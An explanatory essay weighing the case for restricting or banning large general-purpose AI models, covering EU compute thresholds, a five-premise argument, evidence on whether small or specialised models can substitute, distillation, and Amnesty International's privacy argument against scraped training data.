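# Restricting or Prohibiting Large General-Purpose AI Models: The Arguments For and Against

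## What is proposed, what the alternative is, and the argument in five premises

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, translating and writing software. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini. Some human rights groups, researchers, legal scholars and legislators argue that nobody needs to build very large models of this kind, and that the law should prohibit them or remove the incentives to build them. Others accept that the models will exist and want to manage their harms with guardrails (safety training, filters, testing, monitoring and usage rules). European Union law takes the second approach.

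People favour restriction for different reasons. Some object to how companies gathered the training data, some to the electricity and money the models take, and some to the models' lack of a definite purpose, while others fear that people will lose control of the models. These groups would therefore restrict different things, and an objection that refutes one argument for restriction may not refute another.

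### General, large and generative

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the model scores well on some task, and the choice of task separates specialised models from general-purpose ones. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a specialised model. They start with the task and collect examples with known answers, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. They train the model to reproduce the answers for some of these examples, then measure how often it gets the rest right.

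A general-purpose model does not need data labelled in this way. In a method called self-supervision, developers hide some of the words in ordinary text and train the model to fill the gaps (in chatbots, to guess the next word), so the text itself supplies the answers. A model that does this well over an enormous range of text develops an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. Another company can then adapt the model for its own purposes without knowing how the original developers built it, and those developers need not know what the purposes are. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code, whereas a specialised model usually has to be rebuilt from scratch for a new task.

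The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train it and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria is still excluded if its abilities are too narrow, and one that doesn't meet them is included if its abilities are broad enough.

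The Commission's examples show that "large", "general" and "generative" are separate properties. A weather model or a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is at ten times the threshold but still specialised. A music generator trained with the same amount of compute is both large and generative, but it can only produce songs with sung lyrics. One language model with only 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while another with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it because its developers used 3.3 trillion. Wang and colleagues add the example of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which was trained with self-supervision but does not produce fluent new text.

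This matters for policy because each rule targets one property. A limit on size alone would cover the weather model, which hardly anyone wants to ban. A ban on generative products would miss a system that plans and acts without producing anything a consumer would recognise as content.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, is the usual measure of size in law. For a standard language model there is a simple estimate:

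C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 63 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties. With the same training data, a model would reach that second threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

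The worked case uses modest compute by current standards. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, put the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eighty times as much as the worked case. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate an eightyfold increase takes less than three years. At one point it had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number will have risen since.

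The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them at a time, so P must count only the parameters in use or the estimate will be too high. A second method, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission applies it to an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed, and gets about 10²³ FLOP. This method is more useful to an inspector who has a data centre's records but not the developer's design. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent either way.

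### From rules on use to outright bans

The mildest policy regulates how people use a model, not the model itself. An employer who screens applicants with AI, for example, must obey discrimination law whichever model they use. Wang and colleagues favour such rules, arguing that a children's story and a legal brief raise quite different worries even when the same model wrote both.

Guardrails can apply to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models in the EU must document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able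 to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers that meet these requirements may build models of any size.

Licensing goes further, because a developer needs a permit before training or selling a model and the regulator can refuse one. A ban unless conditions are met is stricter still, because the developer may not proceed until it proves that it meets them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that developers of the most capable systems give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building them. This requirement resembles a demanding guardrail, but it works as a prohibition if no developer can give the guarantees.

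Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also proposes a compute cap, a fixed limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train or run a model. Chips with built-in security features would help enforce it. The cap is meant to support a ban on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans, because Aguirre fears people could not control them. Highly capable systems that lack the full combination, which he calls "Tool AI", would stay legal. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Some legislators in the US and UK have written restrictions on advanced AI into bills.

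The last kind of policy bans a class of products. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) calls on states to prohibit "standalone" generative AI built with unlawful web scraping, which Amnesty regards as a mass invasion of privacy. A standalone product is one that a company sells for its generative abilities alone, such as a chatbot or an image generator. A word processor with an optional writing assistant is not standalone, so the same model could be illegal on one website and legal inside an office program. The ban covers bulk collection of data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", which suggests that a developer who built in such protection could carry on. Amnesty's press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), omits that phrase from its definition and so describes a wider ban.

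These policies cannot be ranked neatly by strictness. Amnesty's ban is absolute, but it would not cover a very large model trained on data that people had agreed to share. Aguirre's cap would block that model but allow a small chatbot built entirely on scraped data.

### The five premises

Whatever form the restriction takes, the full case for it runs as follows.

1. Smaller or specialised models give most of the benefits.
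2. Scale and generality bring serious harms.
3. Guardrails cannot reduce these harms enough.
4. Restriction can work.
5. Restriction costs less than it saves.

Therefore nobody needs to build large general-purpose models, and the law should restrict them.

A little algebra helps to show how the premises fit together. Let H be the harm that the models would do under present rules and B the benefit they would bring. Guardrails remove a share g of the harm and restriction removes a share r. If the large models go, smaller ones still deliver a share s of the benefit. Let K be what it costs to enforce a restriction, over and above the cost of guardrails. Restriction is then the better policy when

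(r − g) × H > (1 − s) × B + K

Premise 1 puts s close to one, premise 2 makes H large, premise 3 keeps g small and premise 4 keeps r well above g. Premise 5 is the inequality itself, which does not follow from the other four alone because it also depends on B and K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 100 and B is 200. Guardrails remove half the harm, restriction removes 70 per cent of it, and smaller models preserve nine-tenths of the benefit. Restriction then prevents 20 more units of harm than guardrails do, but it also gives up 20 units of benefit. If enforcement costs anything, restriction is the worse option, even though the harms are grave and guardrails miss half of them.

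The argument depends on each premise. If the models cause no harm, a ban has nothing to prevent. If guardrails work as well as a ban, the ban adds no benefit. If developers move abroad or continue in secret, r falls, and the public bears the burden of a restriction that has little effect. If the policy works but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, it should not pass.

A large enough H can outweigh any loss of benefit, so a ban could be justified without premise 1. Someone who expects superintelligence to end in human extinction could support a ban even if only large models could cure some disease. But that person would be asking society to give up something valuable, and could no longer say that the models need not be built. That claim is the first half of the conclusion, and it fails without premise 1. Advocates also mean different things by the premise. Amnesty points to small language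 models trained on local or industry data, while Aguirre's Tool AI may be very powerful.

Not everyone would accept this calculation. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never a proportionate interference with privacy, however useful its products, and on that view B should not be counted. Premise 3 still applies, though. Under the human rights test Amnesty sets out, a state that interferes with privacy must use the least restrictive measure that achieves a legitimate aim. If a ban is held to the same standard, its supporters must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim.

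An objector can grant premise 2 and reject any of the other four. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), a blog post by a former debate coach, lays out the standard replies without citing evidence for either side. "The harms are manageable" contradicts premise 3. "Bans create criminals" and "the ban is unenforceable" contradict premise 4. "Nobody else will" challenges both premise 4 and premise 5, since a country that bans alone may forgo the benefits and still suffer many of the harms. The coach grants premise 2, calling generative AI a "mental poison" and wishing that people could disinvent it, but opposes a state ban because developers would build the models regardless.

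Wang and colleagues make a subtler objection to part of premise 2. They accept that AI does serious harm in hiring, lending and elsewhere, but they doubt that a model's scale is a good guide to where harm will occur. The features that all uses of a general-purpose model share tend to be technical, such as size and compute, and these do not correspond to any particular harm. Rules aimed at them are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A supporter of restriction has to answer this with harms that come from building a large model, however it is later used. Possible examples are scraping, energy use and loss of control.

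### Who would restrict what

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote an early critique of large language models with Emily Bender and others in 2021. According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, that paper raised the question of whether society should build such models at all. In 2023 the institute itself called for urgent regulatory scrutiny, which is much weaker than a ban. The journalist Karen Hao has also criticised the pursuit of ever larger models.

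The second group is legal scholars. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues complain that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some systems should exist. They call transparency and ethics codes half measures, useful but too weak by themselves, and would prohibit outright only "the most dangerous designs and deployments".

| Camp | What it would restrict | Main reason |
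|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Standalone generative products built on unlawful web scraping | Mass collection of personal data without consent |
| Gebru, Hao and the AI Now Institute | The drive towards ever larger models; no single agreed ban | Environmental cost, unaccountable data, power in a few companies |
| Aguirre and Miotti | Superintelligence; for Aguirre also autonomous general AI at human level, and compute above a cap | Loss of human control |
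| Hartzog and colleagues | The most dangerous designs and deployments, with binding duties for the rest | Procedural rules leave companies' power intact |
| Defenders of use-based regulation, such as Wang and colleagues | Harmful uses, whatever the model | Size and compute are poor guides to harm |

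## Can smaller or specialised models do the same work?

Premise 1 is that s, the share of the benefit that remains without the large models, is close to one. Nobody has measured s. People argue about it using evidence from individual systems and tests on particular tasks, and the answer varies by task.

The premise also conflates small size with specialisation. A small model can be general and a specialised one can be large, so the success of one kind is little evidence that the other would succeed.

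### AlphaFold and other single-purpose models

Karen Hao told a conference at MIT in March 2026 that "this scale is unnecessary," according to MIT News' *What's the right path for AI?* Her main example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists need the shape to understand what a protein does, and finding one by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the program's results in a blind contest on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

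Hao said that AlphaFold needed no fast supercomputing, because the model and its datasets were small. On compute she is roughly right. Jumper and colleagues trained the model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then fine-tuned it for four more days. Each core has a peak speed of about 61.5 trillion operations a second. If the cores reached 40 per cent of their peak (an assumption, but a reasonable one), eleven days of training took

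128 × (61.5 × 10¹²) × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 3% of the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, and about 1/170,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The team trained five final models and an earlier one that helped train them, but even six full runs would use less than a fifth of the Commission's threshold. Others have done similar work more cheaply. Training RoseTTAFold, an open-source protein-folding model, took four weeks on eight graphics chips, which would have cost about $10,000 in 2023, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

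The program used both small and large datasets. Laboratories had worked out the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, which is a small collection. But the program also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, and one of the databases it searches for them holds 2.2 billion sequences. When the team removed that database and another large one, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. The team also used the earlier model to predict structures for 355,993 more sequences, and drew three-quarters of the final training examples from these predictions. Hao is still right that all the data concerned proteins.

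AlphaFold had advantages that few projects have: a public archive built up by laboratories over decades, a clear right answer for every protein, and a regular blind contest to check predictions. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models, concludes that a lack of data holds biology back more than a lack of compute does. Most of the models are small, and the largest training runs for biology-only models use about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading general models.

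AlphaFold doesn't establish premise 1, though, because the premise requires small models to supply what people now get from large ones. AlphaFold provides a benefit that chatbots never did, and it can't translate a letter or debug a program. It shows that some very valuable AI needs little scale, which hardly anyone disputes. Hao's other example, the nonprofit Climate Change AI, doesn't establish the premise either. It documents specialised models that steady electricity grids, cut the energy use of buildings and optimise supply chains, but few people would have given those jobs to a chatbot.

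To develop the drug rentosertib, the company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein to attack and another to propose molecules that would attack it. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that in September 2026 doctors gave the drug to the first patient in a large final-stage trial against lung scarring. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well, so the drug's value is not yet known. The software that proposed the molecules is generative AI, but it is specialised. A restriction on large general-purpose models would not cover it, but a loosely drafted ban on "generative AI" might.

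### Gebru's language organisations

Speech recognition and translation are a fairer test, because the big companies' models also do these jobs. Timnit Gebru, who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, works with several small organisations in this field. Te Hiku Media, a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted to transcribe its archive of recordings so that learners could hear how their elders spoke. Hao told the AI Now Institute that the broadcaster consulted the community throughout, collected the data with people's agreement and refused to give any of it to large technology companies. Lesan works on Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP on Ghanaian ones.

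*Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) reports that after Meta announced a single model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told several of these groups to close, and customers asked them to come back once they covered more languages. Gebru proposes a federation in which the groups share data and offer customers a common interface. Shared hardware would also help. Her institute calculated that a computing cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year.

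If Gebru is right about the investors, s is not fixed. Large models may hold back the alternatives that would replace them, so a comparison made today would understate what small developers could do in a market without large models. This is a good argument, but it is hard to test while those models are on the market.

Her argument about quality is weaker. She points to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which doctors have used to transcribe notes and which has inserted violent sentences that nobody spoke. Older speech recognition systems got words wrong but did not make up passages. However, the largest version of Whisper has only about 1.5 billion parameters, and it only transcribes and translates. It is much closer to a specialised model than to a chatbot, so its failure is stronger evidence against models that generate fluent text than against large models. In these interviews,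 neither Gebru nor Hao compares the error rates of the community systems with those of Meta's or OpenAI's. The case for Te Hiku Media rests on consent and local control, which matter regardless of which system is more accurate.

### Small and large models on the same task

*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compared a small specialised model with GPT-3.5, the much larger model behind the original ChatGPT, at sorting written survey answers into 16 topics at Walmart. The team trained the small model, which was based on RoBERTa, a 2019 model closely related to BERT, on 21,000 answers that people had already labelled. On about 10,000 new answers, it reached an F1 score of 96 per cent, while GPT-3.5 reached 83 per cent with the team's best instructions. (F1 combines two measures: the share of answers placed in a topic that belong there, and the share of answers belonging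 there that the model found.) The small model finished in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took almost six hours in the simplest set-up.

A current model would surely do better than GPT-3.5, which is old, but it could beat the small model by at most four points, because the small model already scores 96 per cent. The team also looked at 100 answers that the small model had sorted correctly and GPT-3.5 had not. In 42 of them GPT-3.5 had picked too general a topic, for example filing a request for information about working hours under communication when Walmart files it under shifts. A model can't work out from general knowledge where a company files its complaints. The small model had 21,000 examples of Walmart's filing to learn from, while GPT-3.5 had a handful.

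The team estimated that labelling those examples by hand cost about $11,000, while GPT-3.5 sorted all 10,000 answers for $16. At that price the labelling pays for itself only after about 6.9 million answers, even if running the small model is free. Walmart may well collect that many, but a small charity will not. The best result, 97.5 per cent, came from using both models. The small model sorted every answer, and GPT-3.5 took over where the small model's confidence was below one half. The added expense was 4.4 per cent of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone.

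Other tests on text have come out in much the same way:

| Task | Small model after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting survey answers into 16 topics | RoBERTa-based model: 96% | GPT-3.5: 83% |
| Questions about compass directions | Gemma, 1 billion parameters: 100% | Mistral-Small, 24 billion: 41%; the same Gemma untrained: 4.38% |
| Questions about smart-home security | T5-base: 0.52 | Llama-3.3, 70 billion: 0.45 |

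The perfect score on compass directions in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) looks the most impressive of these results but is probably the weakest evidence. The paper attributes the score to the model's mastery of the sentence patterns in the dataset. That is useful if future questions follow the same patterns, but it is no evidence that the model could give someone directions in practice. In the security test from *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs* (2025), the trained small model beat the large ones, but its F1 score was only 0.52 on a scale from zero to one. Before training, the large models were well ahead. Without extra context, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and T5-base 0.16.

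Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. The smallest were competitive with GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, which were given at most a few examples. Here too the large models are several years old. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (2026) compares models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks, using a score that combines performance with efficiency. A small model can rank first on such a score while making more mistakes than a larger one, so the score is useful to a buyer on a budget but does not show that the small model does the same work.

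All three tests in the table compared a small model trained for the task with a large one that was not. Finding out which is better in principle would require training both, but the comparison is fair for Premise 1, which is only about whether the small model is good enough. Each small model won on a task that someone had defined in advance, with examples and correct answers, so the tests don't show how these models would handle requests that nobody anticipated.

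Outside language, the case for small models is stronger. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) collects results from several fields. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as deep learning at predicting patients' outcomes from their health records. A model that uses one gigabyte of memory performs well at outlining organs and tumours in medical images. One household robot that serves food relies on a 22-megabyte vision model from 2016. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the field overvalues scale, though they don't claim that scale is useless. They also found that scores on many tasks, including some in language, level off as models grow. Later results in mathematics, described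 below, contradict that finding for language models, at least on hard problems.

### Why training on everything helps with one thing

What a model learns from one kind of data can improve its results on another, an effect called transfer. Training on recipes and court judgments, for example, can make a model better at programming. Predicting the next word of a recipe, a judgment or a computer program requires some of the same abilities, such as keeping track of what a pronoun refers to or what follows from a condition. The parameters a model develops for these abilities on one kind of text are then available for the others. A developer can therefore adapt the model to a new task with fewer examples than training one from scratch would require.

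Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and asked how much extra Python a model without the earlier training would have needed to do as well. They called this quantity the effective data transferred and found that it roughly follows

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

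where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. For text and Python, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore gets about 2.4 times as much out of its earlier reading (10 to the power 0.38). To gain as much by collecting more Python, a developer would need over a hundred times as much of it.

The formula holds when examples of the task are scarce, and the models in the experiment were tiny by current standards. Still, it explains the pattern in the head-to-head tests. A larger model compensates for having fewer examples, so scale is much more useful to someone with three examples, or none, than it was to Walmart, which had 21,000. Smaller models also benefit from transfer. RoBERTa had trained on a large, varied body of text before training on any survey answers.

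The same thing happens within biology. ESMFold predicts protein structures from the internal representations of a model trained only on protein sequences. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it skips the computationally demanding comparison with related proteins that AlphaFold needs, and researchers have used it to predict more than 600 million structures. Much specialised work now builds on broad models like this. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, and 58 of them started from the ESM-2 family.

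This breadth requires more compute. By Epoch AI's count, the most demanding protein language models use about ten times as much as specialised models like AlphaFold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts one of them, which has 100 billion parameters, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the Commission's threshold. A low cap on compute would cover this model, but a restriction on generality would not, because it can't hold a conversation.

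### Mathematics and diagnosis

General models have overtaken specialised ones most visibly in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the best school-age mathematicians six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems built for mathematics. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42.

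A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). This time both entries were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the time limit. In July 2026 a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got full marks.

These scores don't come from a controlled experiment. The problems change every year, and the later systems benefited from a year or two of general progress. Google DeepMind also mixed general and specialised approaches. It used its general model, Gemini, to translate training problems for AlphaProof into Lean, and it gave the version of Gemini that competed in 2025 extra training on mathematical solutions. Specialised systems improved as well. Aristotle, which the start-up Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, solved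 five of the six problems from 2025. Specialisation still works in mathematics, but the general models showed that developers can do without it, and the same models can also do other tasks, such as writing essays.

Harder tests support the same conclusion. The top tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, is meant to challenge researchers. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship at the time, had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version. In December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026), a team of AI agents proved one case of a famous conjecture in number theory. The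 agents ran on a general model, an unreleased version of Gemini 4, with a good deal of added machinery. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

The evidence from medicine is less clear. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program that makes a general language model act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the program and human generalists worked through the same simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the program was right 83 per cent of the time and doctors with reference books 36 per cent. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

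These striking numbers come from a comparison with doctors. Testing premise 1 would require running the same panel on a small language model, or on one trained only on medicine, and seeing how far the score drops. The health-record studies that Varoquaux and colleagues cite don't settle premise 1 either, because predicting one outcome from a fixed list of measurements is a much narrower task than choosing among thousands of diseases while deciding which test to order next.

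| System | Kind | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Specialised | Predicted protein structures |
| Insilico's drug software | Specialised and generative | Proposed the molecule for rentosertib |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised, with help from a general model | 28 of 42 at the 2024 Olympiad |
| Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 entries | General, the first with extra training in mathematics | 35 of 42 each |
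| RedNote's 2026 entry | Large language model | 42 of 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath |
| Google DeepMind's agents | General model with added tools and a human guide | Proved one case of a conjecture |
| MAI-DxO | General model with added software | 83% on very hard diagnoses |

### Small models inside larger jobs

Much of what people want from AI is work with many steps, most of them routine. An agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out such a task, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It may call the model dozens of times for a single task, often for something trivial like putting a date into the right format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) proposes using small language models for these trivial calls, meaning models that run on ordinary consumer devices (in 2025, mostly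 those below 10 billion parameters). Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for one with 70 to 175 billion.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" examines three open-source agents and estimates what share of their model calls a suitably trained small model could handle. The estimates are about 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at the screen. These are judgements, and the team did not swap the models and measure the results. The authors work at Nvidia, whose chips run models of every size and which also makes several of the small models they praise. Nvidia earns so much from data centres that it has no obvious reason to talk customers out of large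 models, which lends the argument some credibility, but it does have small models of its own to promote.

One objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will always do better, even on narrow tasks, because it understands language better in general. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can cheaply fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough, or let it work for longer on each answer. They add that agents break hard problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. In the design they suggest for conversational agents, however, a large model can still divide up the work and hand it to small ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends small models by default but large ones for long chains of reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety.

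Replacing 60 per cent of calls is very useful to a company trying to cut its bills, but it may give premise 1 much less support, because a job with a missing step is often useless. Suppose a task takes ten calls, all of which must succeed. If a small model handles six perfectly and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each of the other four, it completes the whole task 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small share of difficult steps can account for most of the value. Belcak and colleagues want large models used sparingly and never say they should disappear. Their design depends on having large models in reserve, which a prohibition would remove.

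### Small models that learn from large ones

Many of the best small models also get their abilities from large ones, through a method called distillation. The developer collects a large model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, then trains the small model on them until it gives similar answers. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Belcak and colleagues recommend distillation as one way to move an agent from a large model to small ones. In their method, the developer records 10,000 to 100,000 of the agent's calls to the large model, removes personal data, groups the calls by type and trains a small specialist model on each group.

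DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a family of small models on reasoning written by its large model R1. Belcak and colleagues note that the one with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading commercial models of 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, compares this method with learning by trial and error. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 per cent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition when trained by trial and error, and 72.6 per cent when trained instead on R1's answers. This is a single experiment, and longer training might have narrowed the gap, but it suggests that the smaller model learned something from R1's answers that it could not easily have learned alone.

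Small models in the head-to-head tests also depended on larger ones. Google used distillation to train its Gemma 3 models, including the small one that won on compass directions. Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models to teach the small ones that Sood and Savelka later tuned. Anyone who cites these small models as proof that large ones are unnecessary has to explain how the next generation of small models would be trained without them.

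Some models, including RoBERTa, T5 and AlphaFold, were trained without a larger teacher, although AlphaFold's final models learned partly from the predictions of an earlier model of the same design. If new large models were banned, developers could still use those already published to train small ones, which would keep improving for a time before levelling off somewhere near the last legal teacher. Belcak and colleagues mention a model with 1.7 billion parameters that matched models of 70 billion from two years earlier on tests of language understanding and following instructions. If the pattern held, a ban would deprive people of existing large models' abilities for only a few years, though they would wait longer for abilities that no large model had reached when the ban began.

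Ending distillation would not weaken Gebru's argument, because she has no interest in "ChatGPT, but with fewer resources" and asks why anyone needs chatbots at all. Amnesty recommends small language models, so it would have to decide whether one is acceptable if the larger model it was distilled from was trained on scraped text.

### Which tasks small models can take over

Substituting smaller or specialised models works best when people can define a correct answer in advance, have plenty of examples, and will repeat the task often enough to justify preparing them. Such tasks include sorting documents, predicting outcomes from tables of data, outlining organs in scans and handling routine model calls within an AI agent. Predicting protein structure also meets these conditions, although specialised models did not replace large language models there. Premise 1 is sound for these tasks, and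 newer large models are unlikely to change that, because a small model that is right 96 per cent of the time leaves little room for improvement.

The premise that smaller or specialised models can do the same work fails for the hardest problems in mathematics and, on present evidence, for the difficult planning steps in long tasks, where even the strongest advocates of small models keep a large one available. Specialised models also don't suit someone who wants a contract explained one day and a spreadsheet repaired the next. That person has no labelled examples for training a model and would not know which of a hundred specialised models to use. Small general models can meet some of these needs and keep improving, but much of the improvement has come from using large models to train them. These limits weaken Aguirre's version of the premise less than Hao's or Gebru's, because his Tool AI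 may be large and highly capable.

For some of the uses that matter most to the public, nobody has published a comparison that shows whether smaller or specialised models can do the same work. In diagnosis, this would require running MAI-DxO's panel on small models. For Māori, Amharic or Twi, it would require testing the community systems and the large companies' models on the same recordings, with native speakers as judges. Until then, legislators have to guess at s for medicine and for most of the world's languages.

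## Harms attributed to scale: training data, energy and market power

Premise 2 is that scale and generality bring serious harms. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, asked whether ever larger language models were "inevitable or necessary" and listed several harms, which the AI Now Institute summarises. Training produces large carbon emissions, which do most damage to people who benefit least from the models, and only a small elite can afford it. The web text in large datasets leaves out people with poor internet access and people whom harassment has driven away, and the datasets grow too big for anyone to check thoroughly. Google forced out Gebru and Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, over the paper.

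The title refers to a further claim, that a language model strings likely words together without any reference to meaning. That claim looks much weaker as a forecast of what the models could do after their recent results in mathematics. But the complaints about data, energy and money don't depend on that claim.

Legislators need to know the cause of each of these harms. A limit on model size will reduce a harm that grows with size, but a harm that comes from how a company collects data or how a utility generates power can occur with a small model and be avoided with a large one.

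### Amnesty's argument from privacy

Amnesty's briefing of May 2026 contains the most detailed privacy case for a ban. It circulates under two titles, *Violations in the Shell* and *Unlawful by Design*. The argument has five steps:

1. An interference with privacy is permissible only if clear law allows it, its aim is legitimate, and it is necessary and proportionate to that aim.
2. Bulk scraping takes personal data without people's knowledge or consent.
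3. Such indiscriminate collection is never proportionate.
4. Developers cannot build the leading generative products without it.
5. States should therefore prohibit those products.

There is good evidence that companies scrape training data in bulk. Amnesty cites reports that up to 60 per cent of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from millions of web domains. Google trained LaMDA, a predecessor of Gemini, on 1.56 trillion words of public data and web text. The image generator Stable Diffusion depends on LAION-5B, a database of image links and captions that appears to include links to child sexual abuse material. Companies disclose much less about their newer models, but Amnesty's inference that these use the same kind of data, and probably more of it, seems safe.

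The main recommendation is that states "implement a prohibition on standalone generative AI systems" built with unlawful web scraping. This leaves out generative features inside larger products, an exclusion that is hard to justify on privacy grounds. A person whose medical history a company took from a forum is no better off because the resulting model appears in an office program. Companies could also easily avoid the ban by selling a chatbot as a feature of another product.

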